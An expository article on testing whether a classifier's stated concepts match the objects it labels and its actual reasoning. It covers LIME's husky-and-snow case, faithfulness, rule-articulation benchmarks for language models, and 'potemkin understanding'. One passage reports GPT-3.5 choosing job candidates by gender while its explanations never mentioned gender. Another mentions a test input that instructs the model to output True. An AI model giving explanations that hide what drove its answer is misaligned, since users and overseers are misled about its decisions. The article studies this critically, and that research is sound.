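# Testing a model's stated concepts against the objects it classifies and against its reasoning

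## What can an explanation of a classification be checked against?

A classifier assigns inputs to categories. Spam filters are classifiers, as are programs that read X-rays for fractures and large language models asked to label film reviews as favourable or hostile. Most classifiers now learn their task from examples, and nobody writes down the rule they end up with. Engineers, and people whose loans or diagnoses depend on the output, therefore often want an explanation along with the label, such as "wolf, because of the snow".

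An explanation like this attributes a concept to the classifier. A concept is what a thinker or system uses to treat things as one kind. In *Concepts*, their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margolis and Laurence (2023) call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and list categorization among the processes that depend on them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists mostly take concepts to be mental representations rather than abilities, but the definition above fits either view. The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "wolf" is the set of all wolves.

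A stated concept is the feature, rule or definition that a model, or a method applied to it, gives as the basis for the model's judgements. A language model can write one in a sentence. An image classifier usually outputs only labels, so researchers have to apply a separate method to get an explanation.

### The husky in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photos of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They used an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, to turn each photo into numbers, then fitted a simple statistical classifier to those numbers. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's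 colour, position or pose.

To explain single labels they used a method of their own called LIME. It divides a photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then looks for a simple weighted sum over the patches that reproduces the classifier's outputs near the original photo. If f(z) is the classifier's output for an altered copy z, g(z′) is the weighted sum for the list z′ of patches left visible, and π(z) measures how close the copy is to the original, LIME looks for a g with only a few non-zero weights that makes this total small:

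Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

LIME's explanation consists of the image patches with the largest positive weights. The classifier labelled one test photo of a husky in snow "wolf", and the patches in the explanation showed the snow. LIME returns only regions of a picture, so the word "snow" came from the people looking at them.

Ribeiro and his co-authors then showed ten photos with their labels to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier had labeled eight photos correctly, but had labeled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students were asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions after seeing the photos again with the LIME patches. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned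 snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small. No comparison group saw the photos twice without the patches, so a second look may account for part of the change.

A larger study was less encouraging. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on planted cues and asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 to 5. They tested three explanation methods, but not LIME. Participants who did not know that there might be a planted cue gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 with each method and 4 with no explanation, so the explanations lowered the rating but did not lead these participants to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned,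 only those using TCAV, a method that tests for a concept the user specifies in advance, rejected it. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since Ribeiro's students all had training in machine learning, only about half of Adebayo's participants had ever trained a model, and the snow in Ribeiro's study was easy to spot.

### Five checks

If a classifier labels a photo "wolf" and the explanation is "because of the snow", that explanation can be checked against the photo, the label, the classifier's other labels and the process that produced this label.

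1. The label against the object. The animal is a husky, so "wolf" is wrong.
2. The stated feature against the object. There is snow in the photo, so the feature is true of the object: the thing classified really has it.
3. The stated rule against all the model's labels. The rule "wolf if there is snow, husky if not" yields a label for any photo, and one can compare those labels with the classifier's own. Agreement between the two over a specified range of inputs is behavioural match. A rule that also covers light backgrounds would match this classifier better.
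4. The stated concept against the process behind this one label. If the snow in this photo led to this "wolf", the explanation is faithful.
5. The stated reason against what would justify the label. Snow is poor evidence that an animal is a wolf and not a husky, however accurately the explanation describes the classifier.

Accuracy scores measure only whether labels are correct, so a classifier can score well while relying on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and his co-authors also trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly labeled 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME traced its labels to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, accuracy dropped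 to 57.3%. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes more generally that a model with perfect accuracy on a dataset may still have learned to ignore features that bear on the labels.

Behavioural match is harder to achieve than accuracy on a test set, because the stated rule must also fit the model's mistakes, but it doesn't show what process the model used either. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, imagine a model whose labels all fit the rule "contains the word 'lizard'". The model could instead be using the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. A test can't distinguish the two rules unless it includes "zyrpluk". They nonetheless chose to define a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide enough range of examples, which is behavioural match,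 after setting aside the alternative of examining the model's weights and internal activity.

Conversely, an explanation can be correct for one input but not for the classifier's behaviour in general. Snow might account for the label on one photo while the classifier relies on something else for most others. Ribeiro et al. allow for this by requiring only that an explanation fit the model's behaviour near a single input.

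Whether snow justifies the label depends on facts about wolves and huskies, so studying the classifier cannot settle it. Adebayo and colleagues call a cue spurious when it has no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data, and they add that deciding this ultimately takes domain expertise. Philosophers make a related distinction for people, between the motivating reason for which someone made a judgement and the justifying reason that actually supports it.

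### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the vocabulary for the fourth check comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the model's judgement. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

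Two of their rules for testing faithfulness apply to the husky. The test should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The test should not use correct labels either, because wrong predictions have a basis just as right ones do. "Wolf, because of the snow" can be a faithful explanation even though the label is wrong and snow is a bad reason for it.

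Showing that people work better with the explanations also doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do well by trusting the answers with highlighted words, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers. For the same reason, the change of mind among the 27 students is no evidence that LIME was faithful. Ribeiro and his co-authors tested faithfulness separately, on classifiers restricted to at most ten features per input, so that they knew which features the classifiers used. LIME recovered more than 90% of them.

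Ordinary models come with no such list. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which Ribeiro co-wrote, names the missing ground truth as a main obstacle to evaluating explanation methods. Zhou and colleagues modify datasets to create a ground truth. Other researchers check explanations against the model's behaviour instead. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The lizard case is a counterexample in principle. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) raise a practical difficulty for language models in *From Plausible to Actionable*. The same model can give different answers, with different explanations, to the same prompt on different runs.

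Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will differ from it on some inputs. They call for measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an "open validation problem". But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that explanations from 18 language models helped observers predict the models' answers to similar questions, though 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading.

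### In the photo, and used

Whether a feature is in the photo and whether the classifier used it are independent questions, and every combination of answers is possible. Checking the photo for the stated feature therefore neither confirms nor refutes the explanation. Suppose the classifier ignores ears and collars, the husky in the snow wears no collar, and a second photo shows the same dog on a beach.

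| | The classifier used it | The classifier did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is in the photo | Snow behind the husky | The husky's pointed ears |
| The feature is not in the photo | Snow, in the beach photo: the classifier registered pale sand as snow | A collar |

If a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves, "Wolf, because of the pointed ears" is an unfaithful explanation, even if the animal in the photo has pointed ears. If the classifier mistakes pale sand in a beach photo for snow, "Wolf, because of the snow" is faithful to its reasoning but false of the photo. The beach case is invented, but it is easy to believe of a classifier that responds to light backgrounds at the bottom of a picture. One might object that such a classifier only ever had a concept of pale ground, not snow, and that the beach photo does show pale ground. That is a dispute about which concept the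 system has, and it is hardest to settle when the candidate concepts are coextensive, meaning that they differ but apply to exactly the same things.

Experiments have found features that are present in an image but not used by the model. Adebayo and colleagues trained some networks that did not depend on a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. To confirm this, they added the tag to images, and fewer than one in ten moved into the category they were testing. Heat maps meant to mark the influential parts of an image still tended to light up around the tag. A radiologist who checked those maps against the X-ray would have found the tag where the maps marked it, even though the network did not depend on it.

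A model's explanation can also match a text while leaving out something that influenced its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations referred to the candidates' ages, skills and traits, all described in the question. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender. Comparing them with the text of the question would not have revealed the omission.

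Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, met the problem in a setting where they could write down the whole model. They studied Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a model's output among its input features as if they were players sharing a prize. Each feature's share depends on how much the prediction changes once its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. The difficulty is what to assume about the features still unknown. The "observational" version fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones, while the "interventional" version breaks that link. For a linear model, in which each feature xᵢ is multiplied by a coefficient βᵢ and the results are added up, the interventional share is

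βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the feature's average. A feature that the model does not use has a coefficient of zero and gets nothing.

Chen and colleagues fitted a model to health survey data on 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Everyone in the survey has a body mass index, but the model didn't include it, so it played no part in any prediction. Interventional Shapley values gave it no credit. Observational Shapley values gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model used.

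They see a use for each version. A person refused a loan needs to know how the bank's model works, and in their test on loan data, the interventional values were a better guide to lowering the predicted risk of default. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to understand the biology rather than one model of it. In a simulation where 40 genes out of 1,000 determined the response, the observational values recovered more of the right ones. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that works from data and predictions without access to the model, so it has to be true to the data.

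Being true to the data, in this sense, depends on correlations across a population, which no one can see in a single photo. But the choice that Chen and colleagues describe also arises for a single photo. Suppose two people are told that the classifier labeled the husky on the beach "wolf, because of the snow". One points at the sand and considers the explanation refuted. The other replies that the explanation was about the classifier, so the sand has no bearing on whether it is correct. They disagree about whether such an explanation can be tested against the world or only against the model's own reasoning.

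## How well do the rules a model states predict the labels it gives?

The two people arguing over the beach photo could also test the snow rule for behavioural match by counting how often it gives the same label as the classifier on a few hundred more pictures. This test is easier to set up with a language model, because the model can state the rule itself.

The test usually runs as follows.

1. Researchers pick a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and label some examples with it.
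2. The model learns the sorting task, either from examples in its prompt or from further training, known as fine-tuning.
3. The researchers check that the model sorts new inputs as the rule would. Some of these are inputs they have built to separate the rule from similar ones.
4. They ask the model to state its rule in words.
5. They compare the labels that the stated rule would give with the labels the model gave.

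The third step is needed to determine what counts as a correct answer in the fourth. If the model sorts badly, the intended rule doesn't describe its behaviour, so a model that stated that rule would be giving an incorrect account of how it sorts.

### ArticulateRules

Sherburn and colleagues built an early test of this kind, a dataset called ArticulateRules. They finished most of the work by June 2023, so the models they tested are now several generations old. The dataset has 29 rule templates, which they call rule functions, ranging from "contains a digit" to "words are in reverse alphabetical order". Each input is a string of five lower-case words or numbers, and the model has to label it True or False.

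They also created 15 kinds of altered input. Some replace a word with a synonym, a translation or a common misspelling. Others change its case, put spaces inside it or add formatting marks. If every example is in lower case, the examples don't show whether "DOG" satisfies the rule "contains the word 'dog'", but an altered input containing "DOG" does. One kind replaces the list of words with an instruction to label the input True.

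The table gives the results for three OpenAI models that learned the rules from examples in the prompt.

| | Ordinary inputs sorted correctly | Altered inputs sorted correctly | Right rule chosen from two | Right rule stated in own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

Each figure is an average over the three rule functions that the model sorted best, which may differ between models. With 32 problems per function, the last column corresponds to 1, 7 and 69 correct statements out of 96. Curie's score is hard to interpret because the model sorted only 76% of the altered inputs correctly, so the intended rule never closely described its behaviour. GPT-3 is a clearer case of a model that could apply a rule but not state it.

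Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on ordinary inputs and then on altered ones, until it sorted more than 90% of both kinds correctly for ten rules. They then asked it to state the rule in 200 problems, and none of its statements matched the actual rule. For each rule, they next trained it on correct statements of the other rules and tested it on the one left out. It still scored zero on seven of the ten and 40% on its best. It often named the right word but stated the wrong rule. For "ends with 'sharp'", it wrote that the input contains "sharp" and a noun.

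The fine-tuned model also did badly when it only had to choose between two descriptions. For "does not start with the word W", it chose the correct description 8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also scored far below chance on the other negated rule, "does not contain the word W", so the wording of the options may have steered its choice. Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may simply have attached a small classifier to the network's final layer, and that the model had no way to describe what this classifier did.

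They call success on their benchmark necessary but not sufficient for a model to be explaining its own internal process. First, the stated rule can pass every check while the model uses a slightly different one, as in the case of "lizard" and "zyrpluk". Second, the labelled examples are still in the prompt when the model states its rule, so it can infer the most likely rule from them, as any reader could, without drawing on the process that produced its own labels.

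One way to tell a report from an inference is to test whether a model describes itself better than a different model can describe it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies this question under the name "privileged access". It cites 2025 work by Binder, Song, Plunkett and their colleagues on whether models can describe features of their own output distributions, meaning the pattern of answers they tend to give. It then examines whether models can also learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, and whether they do so better than explanation methods derived from other models. ArticulateRules doesn't make this comparison, so even GPT-4's 72% doesn't show that the model had any special knowledge of itself.

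### Matching the labels without finding the rule

A model's stated rule can predict its labels very well and still not be the rule it was supposed to learn. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, measured separately how well GPT-4's rules predicted its labels and whether those rules were correct. They gave the model a task psychologists had used with people, in which the learner works out what an invented adjective such as "wudsy" means. GPT-4 read descriptions of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, with labels showing which were wudsy. After each set, it stated a rule and labelled the objects in the next set. The researchers turned its rules into code, checked much of the code by hand, and ran it on the same objects.

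GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule on 96.3% of objects across 34 rules built from "and", "or" and "not". But its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. For instance, when the true rule was "blue or small", its final rule was "small (triangle or rectangle)", which fitted 70% of the labels it had been shown.

The gap was wider for 78 harder rules, many of which depended on the other objects in the set, such as "same color as another object". In a sample of these rules, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 95.5% of the time, but none of its final statements was equivalent to the true rule. Some were close in practice: for "the unique object that is a blue circle", GPT-4 gave "small blue circle", which fitted 98% of the labels. The two rules pick out nearly the same objects in that set, although only the true rule depends on which other objects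 are present.

Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the high agreement is that GPT-4's rules and labels come from a common representation. But GPT-4 had to explain its rule before labeling the new objects, so it could instead have followed the rule it had just written. Asking for a rule also seems to have changed its labels. Late in the task, its accuracy on the simpler rules was 93.4% when the researchers asked for a rule and 98.7% when they didn't. A stricter test would compare the stated rule with labels from a separate run. Sherburn and colleagues tested labeling and rule-stating separately, and their scores for stating rules were lower, but they used other rules and graded the answers differently.

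### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a stated rule and a model disagree on a fraction e of the inputs from some source. If a researcher draws n inputs from that source at random, the probability that the rule and the model agree on all of them is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 300, this comes to 0.049, so if the two disagreed on 1% of inputs, a run of 300 agreements would happen less than 5% of the time. A researcher who sees such a run can exclude a disagreement rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives roughly 3/n, so excluding a disagreement rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks without a mismatch.

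Published tests are usually much smaller. Sherburn and colleagues found that their fine-tuned GPT-3 sorted every ordinary test input correctly for "contains the word W", but they used only 32 problems per rule function. A perfect score on 32 problems is consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 9%.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher fixed the rule before drawing the inputs. Someone who looks at the labels first and then picks whichever of K candidate rules fits them gives every wrong candidate a chance to survive. The probability that at least one candidate with a disagreement rate of e or more survives n checks can be as high as

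K(1 − e)ⁿ

With 1,000 candidate rules, it takes just under 1,000 checks to limit the chance that any rule with an error rate above 1% passes them all to 5%. Choosing a rule first and then testing it on fresh inputs takes fewer checks.

None of this applies to inputs from a different source. GPT-3, fine-tuned only on ordinary strings, correctly classified 100% of new ordinary strings for "contains the word W", but 45% of strings with formatting marks and 0% of strings that contained an instruction. No number of checks on ordinary strings would have revealed these failures. If no input is more than c times as common in the new source as in the old one, the disagreement rate is at most c times e. If the new source produces inputs that the old one never did, no such c exists, and the old checks don't limit the disagreement rate on those inputs.

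Altered inputs are useful because researchers can design them to test exactly where two rules differ. But they aren't a random sample, so they rule out only the rival rules that someone thought of, and any finite set of examples fits many rules. Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on every kind of altered input except formatting marks, then tested it on strings that contained them. It scored above 90% for only three of the ten rule functions.

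### Passing a rule from one model to another

A program can check whether a string contains "lizard", but not whether a joke is satirical or a story's world is coherent. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested concepts like the last two by having one model convey a rule to another.

The first model, the transmitter, labels texts under a prompt p, such as "does this joke end with a surprise?". The second, the receiver, sees some of the texts with their labels, typically 30, but not the prompt. It writes a prompt p′ that would have produced those labels. The transmitter then labels texts that the receiver hasn't seen, under both p and p′. If m stands for its labels under p and m′ for its labels under p′, the score is the mutual information between them:

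I(m; m′) = Σ P(a, b) · log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

The sum is over the four combinations of yes and no, where a is the label under p and b is the label under p′. The score is zero when one label gives no information about the other. Its maximum is H(m), the entropy of the original labels, which is 1 bit if half of them are yes and less otherwise. A prompt that produces yes labels for almost everything therefore can't score well just because agreement is easy. If both sets of labels split evenly, 90% agreement gives 0.53 bits.

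Mutual information can't distinguish agreement from exact reversal, so Spangher and colleagues also report accuracy. Reversed labels made up only 1.3% of the total score.

They considered simpler tests and rejected them. In one, the receiver saw the labelled texts and had to pick the original prompt from four options. As a control, they swapped the labels for those of an unrelated rule, such as whether the text contains a digit. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, still picked the transmitter's prompt 45% of the time, compared with 47% for the real labels and 25% for guessing. It was choosing a plausible prompt almost regardless of the labels. But in the full procedure, the same swap cut the score from .044 bits to .013. Sherburn and colleagues similarly worried that a model taking their own multiple-choice test might pick whichever option most resembled the inputs.

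Other controls set an upper limit and a baseline for recovery. For the upper limit, the researchers planted rules that a program can check, such as "this text contains at least one question mark". For the baseline, they either shuffled the labels or gave the receiver only the prompt template. They report only the recovery above the higher of these two results. The smallest receiver, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), recovered the planted rules no better than chance. Recovery improved with size up to about 14 billion parameters, then levelled off below perfect recovery.

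Scores were low for the real concepts. In one check on 60 of them, with Llama-3.1-8B as transmitter and Qwen2.5-14B as receiver, the average was .052 bits, which corresponds to about 63% agreement on evenly split labels, where chance would give 50%. A high score would show that the transmitter was applying some rule that words can express, though not necessarily the rule in its prompt. It would also show that a model can state such a rule without seeing the transmitter's workings, which would support the suspicion that a model doesn't need self-knowledge to state its own rule correctly.

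A concept might also fail to get across because the original prompt was badly worded. Spangher and colleagues therefore developed a search procedure, ε-estimation, which looks for better prompts and estimates how much improvement remains. It collects short instructions, combines those that raise the score, and drops any that turn out to add nothing. To estimate how many instructions it has missed, it uses a method for counting species from repeated samples. If the search has found S different instructions, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is

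S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

When many instructions have turned up only once, many more probably remain to be found. The procedure estimates how much the missing ones would add by extending the curve of past gains. On six benchmarks, it matched existing methods or beat them by up to 14%. Its estimate of the best possible prompt covers only the kinds of instructions its search can find, so it leaves out changes of tone, for example.

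### Which concepts get across?

Spangher and colleagues went on to ask how transmission changes as models become more capable. They took 1,270 concepts from eight domains, among them humor, patents and peer review, and 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. For each concept they plotted a score y against an index z of each model's capability. They then fitted both a straight line and a curve that levels off at a ceiling L:

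y = L / (1 + exp(−k(z − z₀)))

Here k sets the curve's steepness and z₀ sets its midpoint. The threshold for success was the score that the three most capable models reached on the planted rules.

| Group | Concepts | Shape of the curve | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches | 321 | Levels off, and not clearly below the threshold | Local patterns, such as a setup and punchline |
| Rising | 884 | Still climbing at the most capable model | Structure of a whole text, such as coherent worldbuilding |
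| Bounded | 65 | Levels off below the threshold | Identity and social groups, such as comic voice |

The score behind these groups, y, is the noise-corrected correlation between one model's labels and the combined labels of the other models. Spangher and colleagues define it in the appendix and say explicitly that it is not mutual information, although the main text reads as if the score were I(m; m′). The models label texts under the concept's definition, and no receiver reconstructs a prompt. A bounded concept is therefore one on which models given the same definition keep disagreeing as they become more capable.

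Bounded concepts differ little from other concepts in the reconstruction test. With 30 labelled texts, Qwen2.5-14B recovered an average of .042 bits for 56 bounded concepts and .051 for 56 comparison concepts from the other groups. Showing it 90 texts instead of 30 lowered both figures slightly. Adding examples to the transmitter's prompt made almost no difference.

Spangher and colleagues connect the bounded concepts with tacit social knowledge, which people pick up by belonging to a community. Their follow-up shows that the texts were also part of the problem. They had tested the 41 bounded humor concepts on short jokes from Reddit, and a short joke can't display a persona that a comedian keeps up over many pieces. When they switched to longer published humor, Qwen2.5-14B's recovery rose by .066 bits on the bounded concepts that could be compared and did not rise on the comparison concepts.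 They also suggest that some labels depend on a point of view the prompt doesn't state, but they have not tested this.

GPT-5.6, a far more capable model, scored below the threshold on all 65 bounded concepts, but also on 64 of the 65 comparison concepts, so this result is little evidence about the bounded ones. A model scores higher when it agrees with the 14 weaker models, and GPT-5.6 agreed with them less even on the planted rules, where it was more accurate than they were.

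The groups are more reliable as a rough overall picture than as a classification of any one concept. When the researchers fitted the curves separately to two halves of the texts, only 15 of the 65 bounded concepts were bounded in both. For 99% of the rising concepts, the data do not determine a ceiling, and the claim that future models may be able to transmit these concepts is an extrapolation.

People often agree on concepts that the models do not agree on. Spangher and colleagues searched for published studies of human agreement on the 65 bounded concepts and found them for 37. People agreed at least moderately on 28 of the 37 (76%), meaning a coefficient of at least .40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained annotators reached .72 on whom a dark-humor meme targets, and trained coders reached .82 on whether a television scene is a parody. Both groups used a fixed codebook,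 so these scores may overstate how much untrained readers would agree.

Models can also agree on labels where people don't. Among the rising and reaching concepts with human studies, people agreed poorly on 53%. One of these is "laugh yield", where human agreement was .12. Models that label jokes alike for this concept can't be converging on a standard that people already share.

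## Does a model that defines a concept correctly also apply it?

The models in the last section had to work out a rule from labelled examples. Testers can also ask a model to define a concept that people already share, such as the haiku, a three-line poem of five, seven and five syllables. In that case they know the correct definition before they start. If a model defines "haiku" correctly but then accepts a poem with eight syllables in the middle line, its label is wrong and also contradicts its own definition. So for concepts that a model has defined correctly, its error rate is also the rate at which its behaviour conflicts with its stated concept.

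Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this rate in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to fill in a missing word in a verse that had to rhyme with "out", it supplied "soft". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

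### Why an exam can work for people and fail for a model

Mancoridis and colleagues start from the question of why short exams work at all. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings with this property:

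if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose that everyone either understands the haiku form or thinks that the middle line has eight syllables. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because anyone who rejects it as a haiku must understand the form. The exam needs only one question because people in this example misunderstand haiku in only one way.

A model might accept every 5-7-5 poem and also any poem about trains. If the test poem isn't about trains, the model rejects it and passes. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on the keystone but differs from f\* somewhere else. The rule about "lizard" and "zyrpluk" also agreed with the correct rule on the tested cases and differed elsewhere. Teachers can usually ignore such rival rules because their pupils don't hold them.

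Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if the set of interpretations open to models, F_l, is the same as the set open to people, F_h. It would be enough for every interpretation open to a model to be open to a person too, even if models don't share every human mistake.

The framework has trouble with slips. People who know what a haiku is sometimes miscount syllables. Under a strict reading of the framework, a person who misjudges one poem has an interpretation other than f\*, and if such slips can happen on any question, no short exam is a keystone for people either. F_h must therefore exclude slips. But then a model's wrong answers also need to be sorted into slips and misunderstandings, and the benchmark counts both the same way.

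### Thirty-two concepts, seven models

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025: Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves, judging 211 (94.2%) correct.

Three tasks tested whether a model could apply the concepts it had defined correctly. In classification, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to write an instance that met extra constraints, such as a slant rhyme on the theme of friendship that includes the word "gravity". In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for generation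 and editing.

These numbers are on different scales. A coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error to make 1 stand for chance:

scaled rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

Halving 0.55 gives a plain error rate of about 27.5%. The doubled figure can be read as the share of questions a model answered at random, if it answered the rest correctly, because half of its random answers would be wrong. A model that reliably answered 45% of the questions and guessed on the others would score 0.55. The generation and editing rates are not doubled, so a score of 0.40 on those tasks means 40% of responses failed. Classification therefore looks like the hardest of the three tasks in the published table, although it had the lowest plain error rate.

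The scaling has misled at least one reader. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers bigger and harder to interpret, and offers a table meant to correct this. The table halves all three columns, so its 20% for generation and editing is half the true figure. Mancoridis and colleagues also seem to have made a mistake. The conference proceedings version of their paper gives an overall classification rate of 0.44, although the rates for the seven models are the same there and average 0.55.

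The overall rates also hide large differences between the domains. The table gives plain error rates, averaged over the seven models.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory had the lowest error rate for classification and by far the highest for generation. The constraints in the generation prompts probably explain much of this. One prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which all the numbers differ and an exact number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A model that knows what Pareto optimality is can still fail by miscounting outcomes. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but each wrote only one response per concept, so each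 model's rate is based on at most nine responses. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing results, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that domain.

### Are the expert labels a firm standard?

The labels for psychological biases rest on judgement, whereas anyone can check a payoff table against the definition of a zero-sum game. Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and paired each post with two biases. Three psychologists, hired through the freelance site Upwork, judged every pair, and their majority vote set the label. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend turns her phone away from him. The psychologists had to judge whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people act from selfish motives.

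Competent judges could disagree about that case. Three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so a majority label can also hide a 2–1 split. The LessWrong post treats this part of the method as close to a joke.

How much could bad labels matter? If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes, a model with a true error rate of e will appear to fail on

e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

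of the questions. The models appeared to fail on about 35% of the Reddit questions. If 10% of the labels were wrong, the true rate would be about 31%, and if 20% were wrong, it would be 25%. Dropping the psychological biases altogether lowers the classification error across the benchmark from 27.5% to about 24%. The doubts about Reddit are reasonable, but the gap between defining and classifying doesn't depend on it.

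### Models that mark their own work

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised tests that need no expert labels. The simpler one measures incoherence. A model writes five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, the researchers show it each example and ask whether it is an instance. They calculate how often the answer conflicts with the category the example was written for, and again double the rate.

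Incoherence averaged 0.22 across nine models, meaning they were inconsistent 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 0.03. Claude-3.5 scored 1.04 on game theory, slightly worse than chance. The high scores are evidence against the idea that the models had merely learned a different but stable concept. A model that consistently applied a 5-8-5 rule for haiku would produce wrong examples and then accept them, so its incoherence would be zero.

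The second test starts from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam widely used to compare models. When a model answers one correctly, it writes and answers five more questions about the same concept, then writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. It grades both versions without being told which is which. The model fails when it rejects its original answer or accepts the deliberately wrong one. The scaled failure rate averaged 0.62.

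Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of mistakes. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. In one of their examples, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not agree with this answer when grading it. The test misses any wrong answer that the model approves, so the real number of mistakes can only be higher.

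This reasoning supports 31%, but not 62%, as the share of answer-and-grade pairs that contain at least one mistake. It doesn't show that the mistakes concern the concept. The grading prompt required models to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was completely correct. A model that caught every planted error but rejected 62% of its original answers would score exactly 0.62, and excessive strictness could produce that pattern as easily as confusion about cousins.

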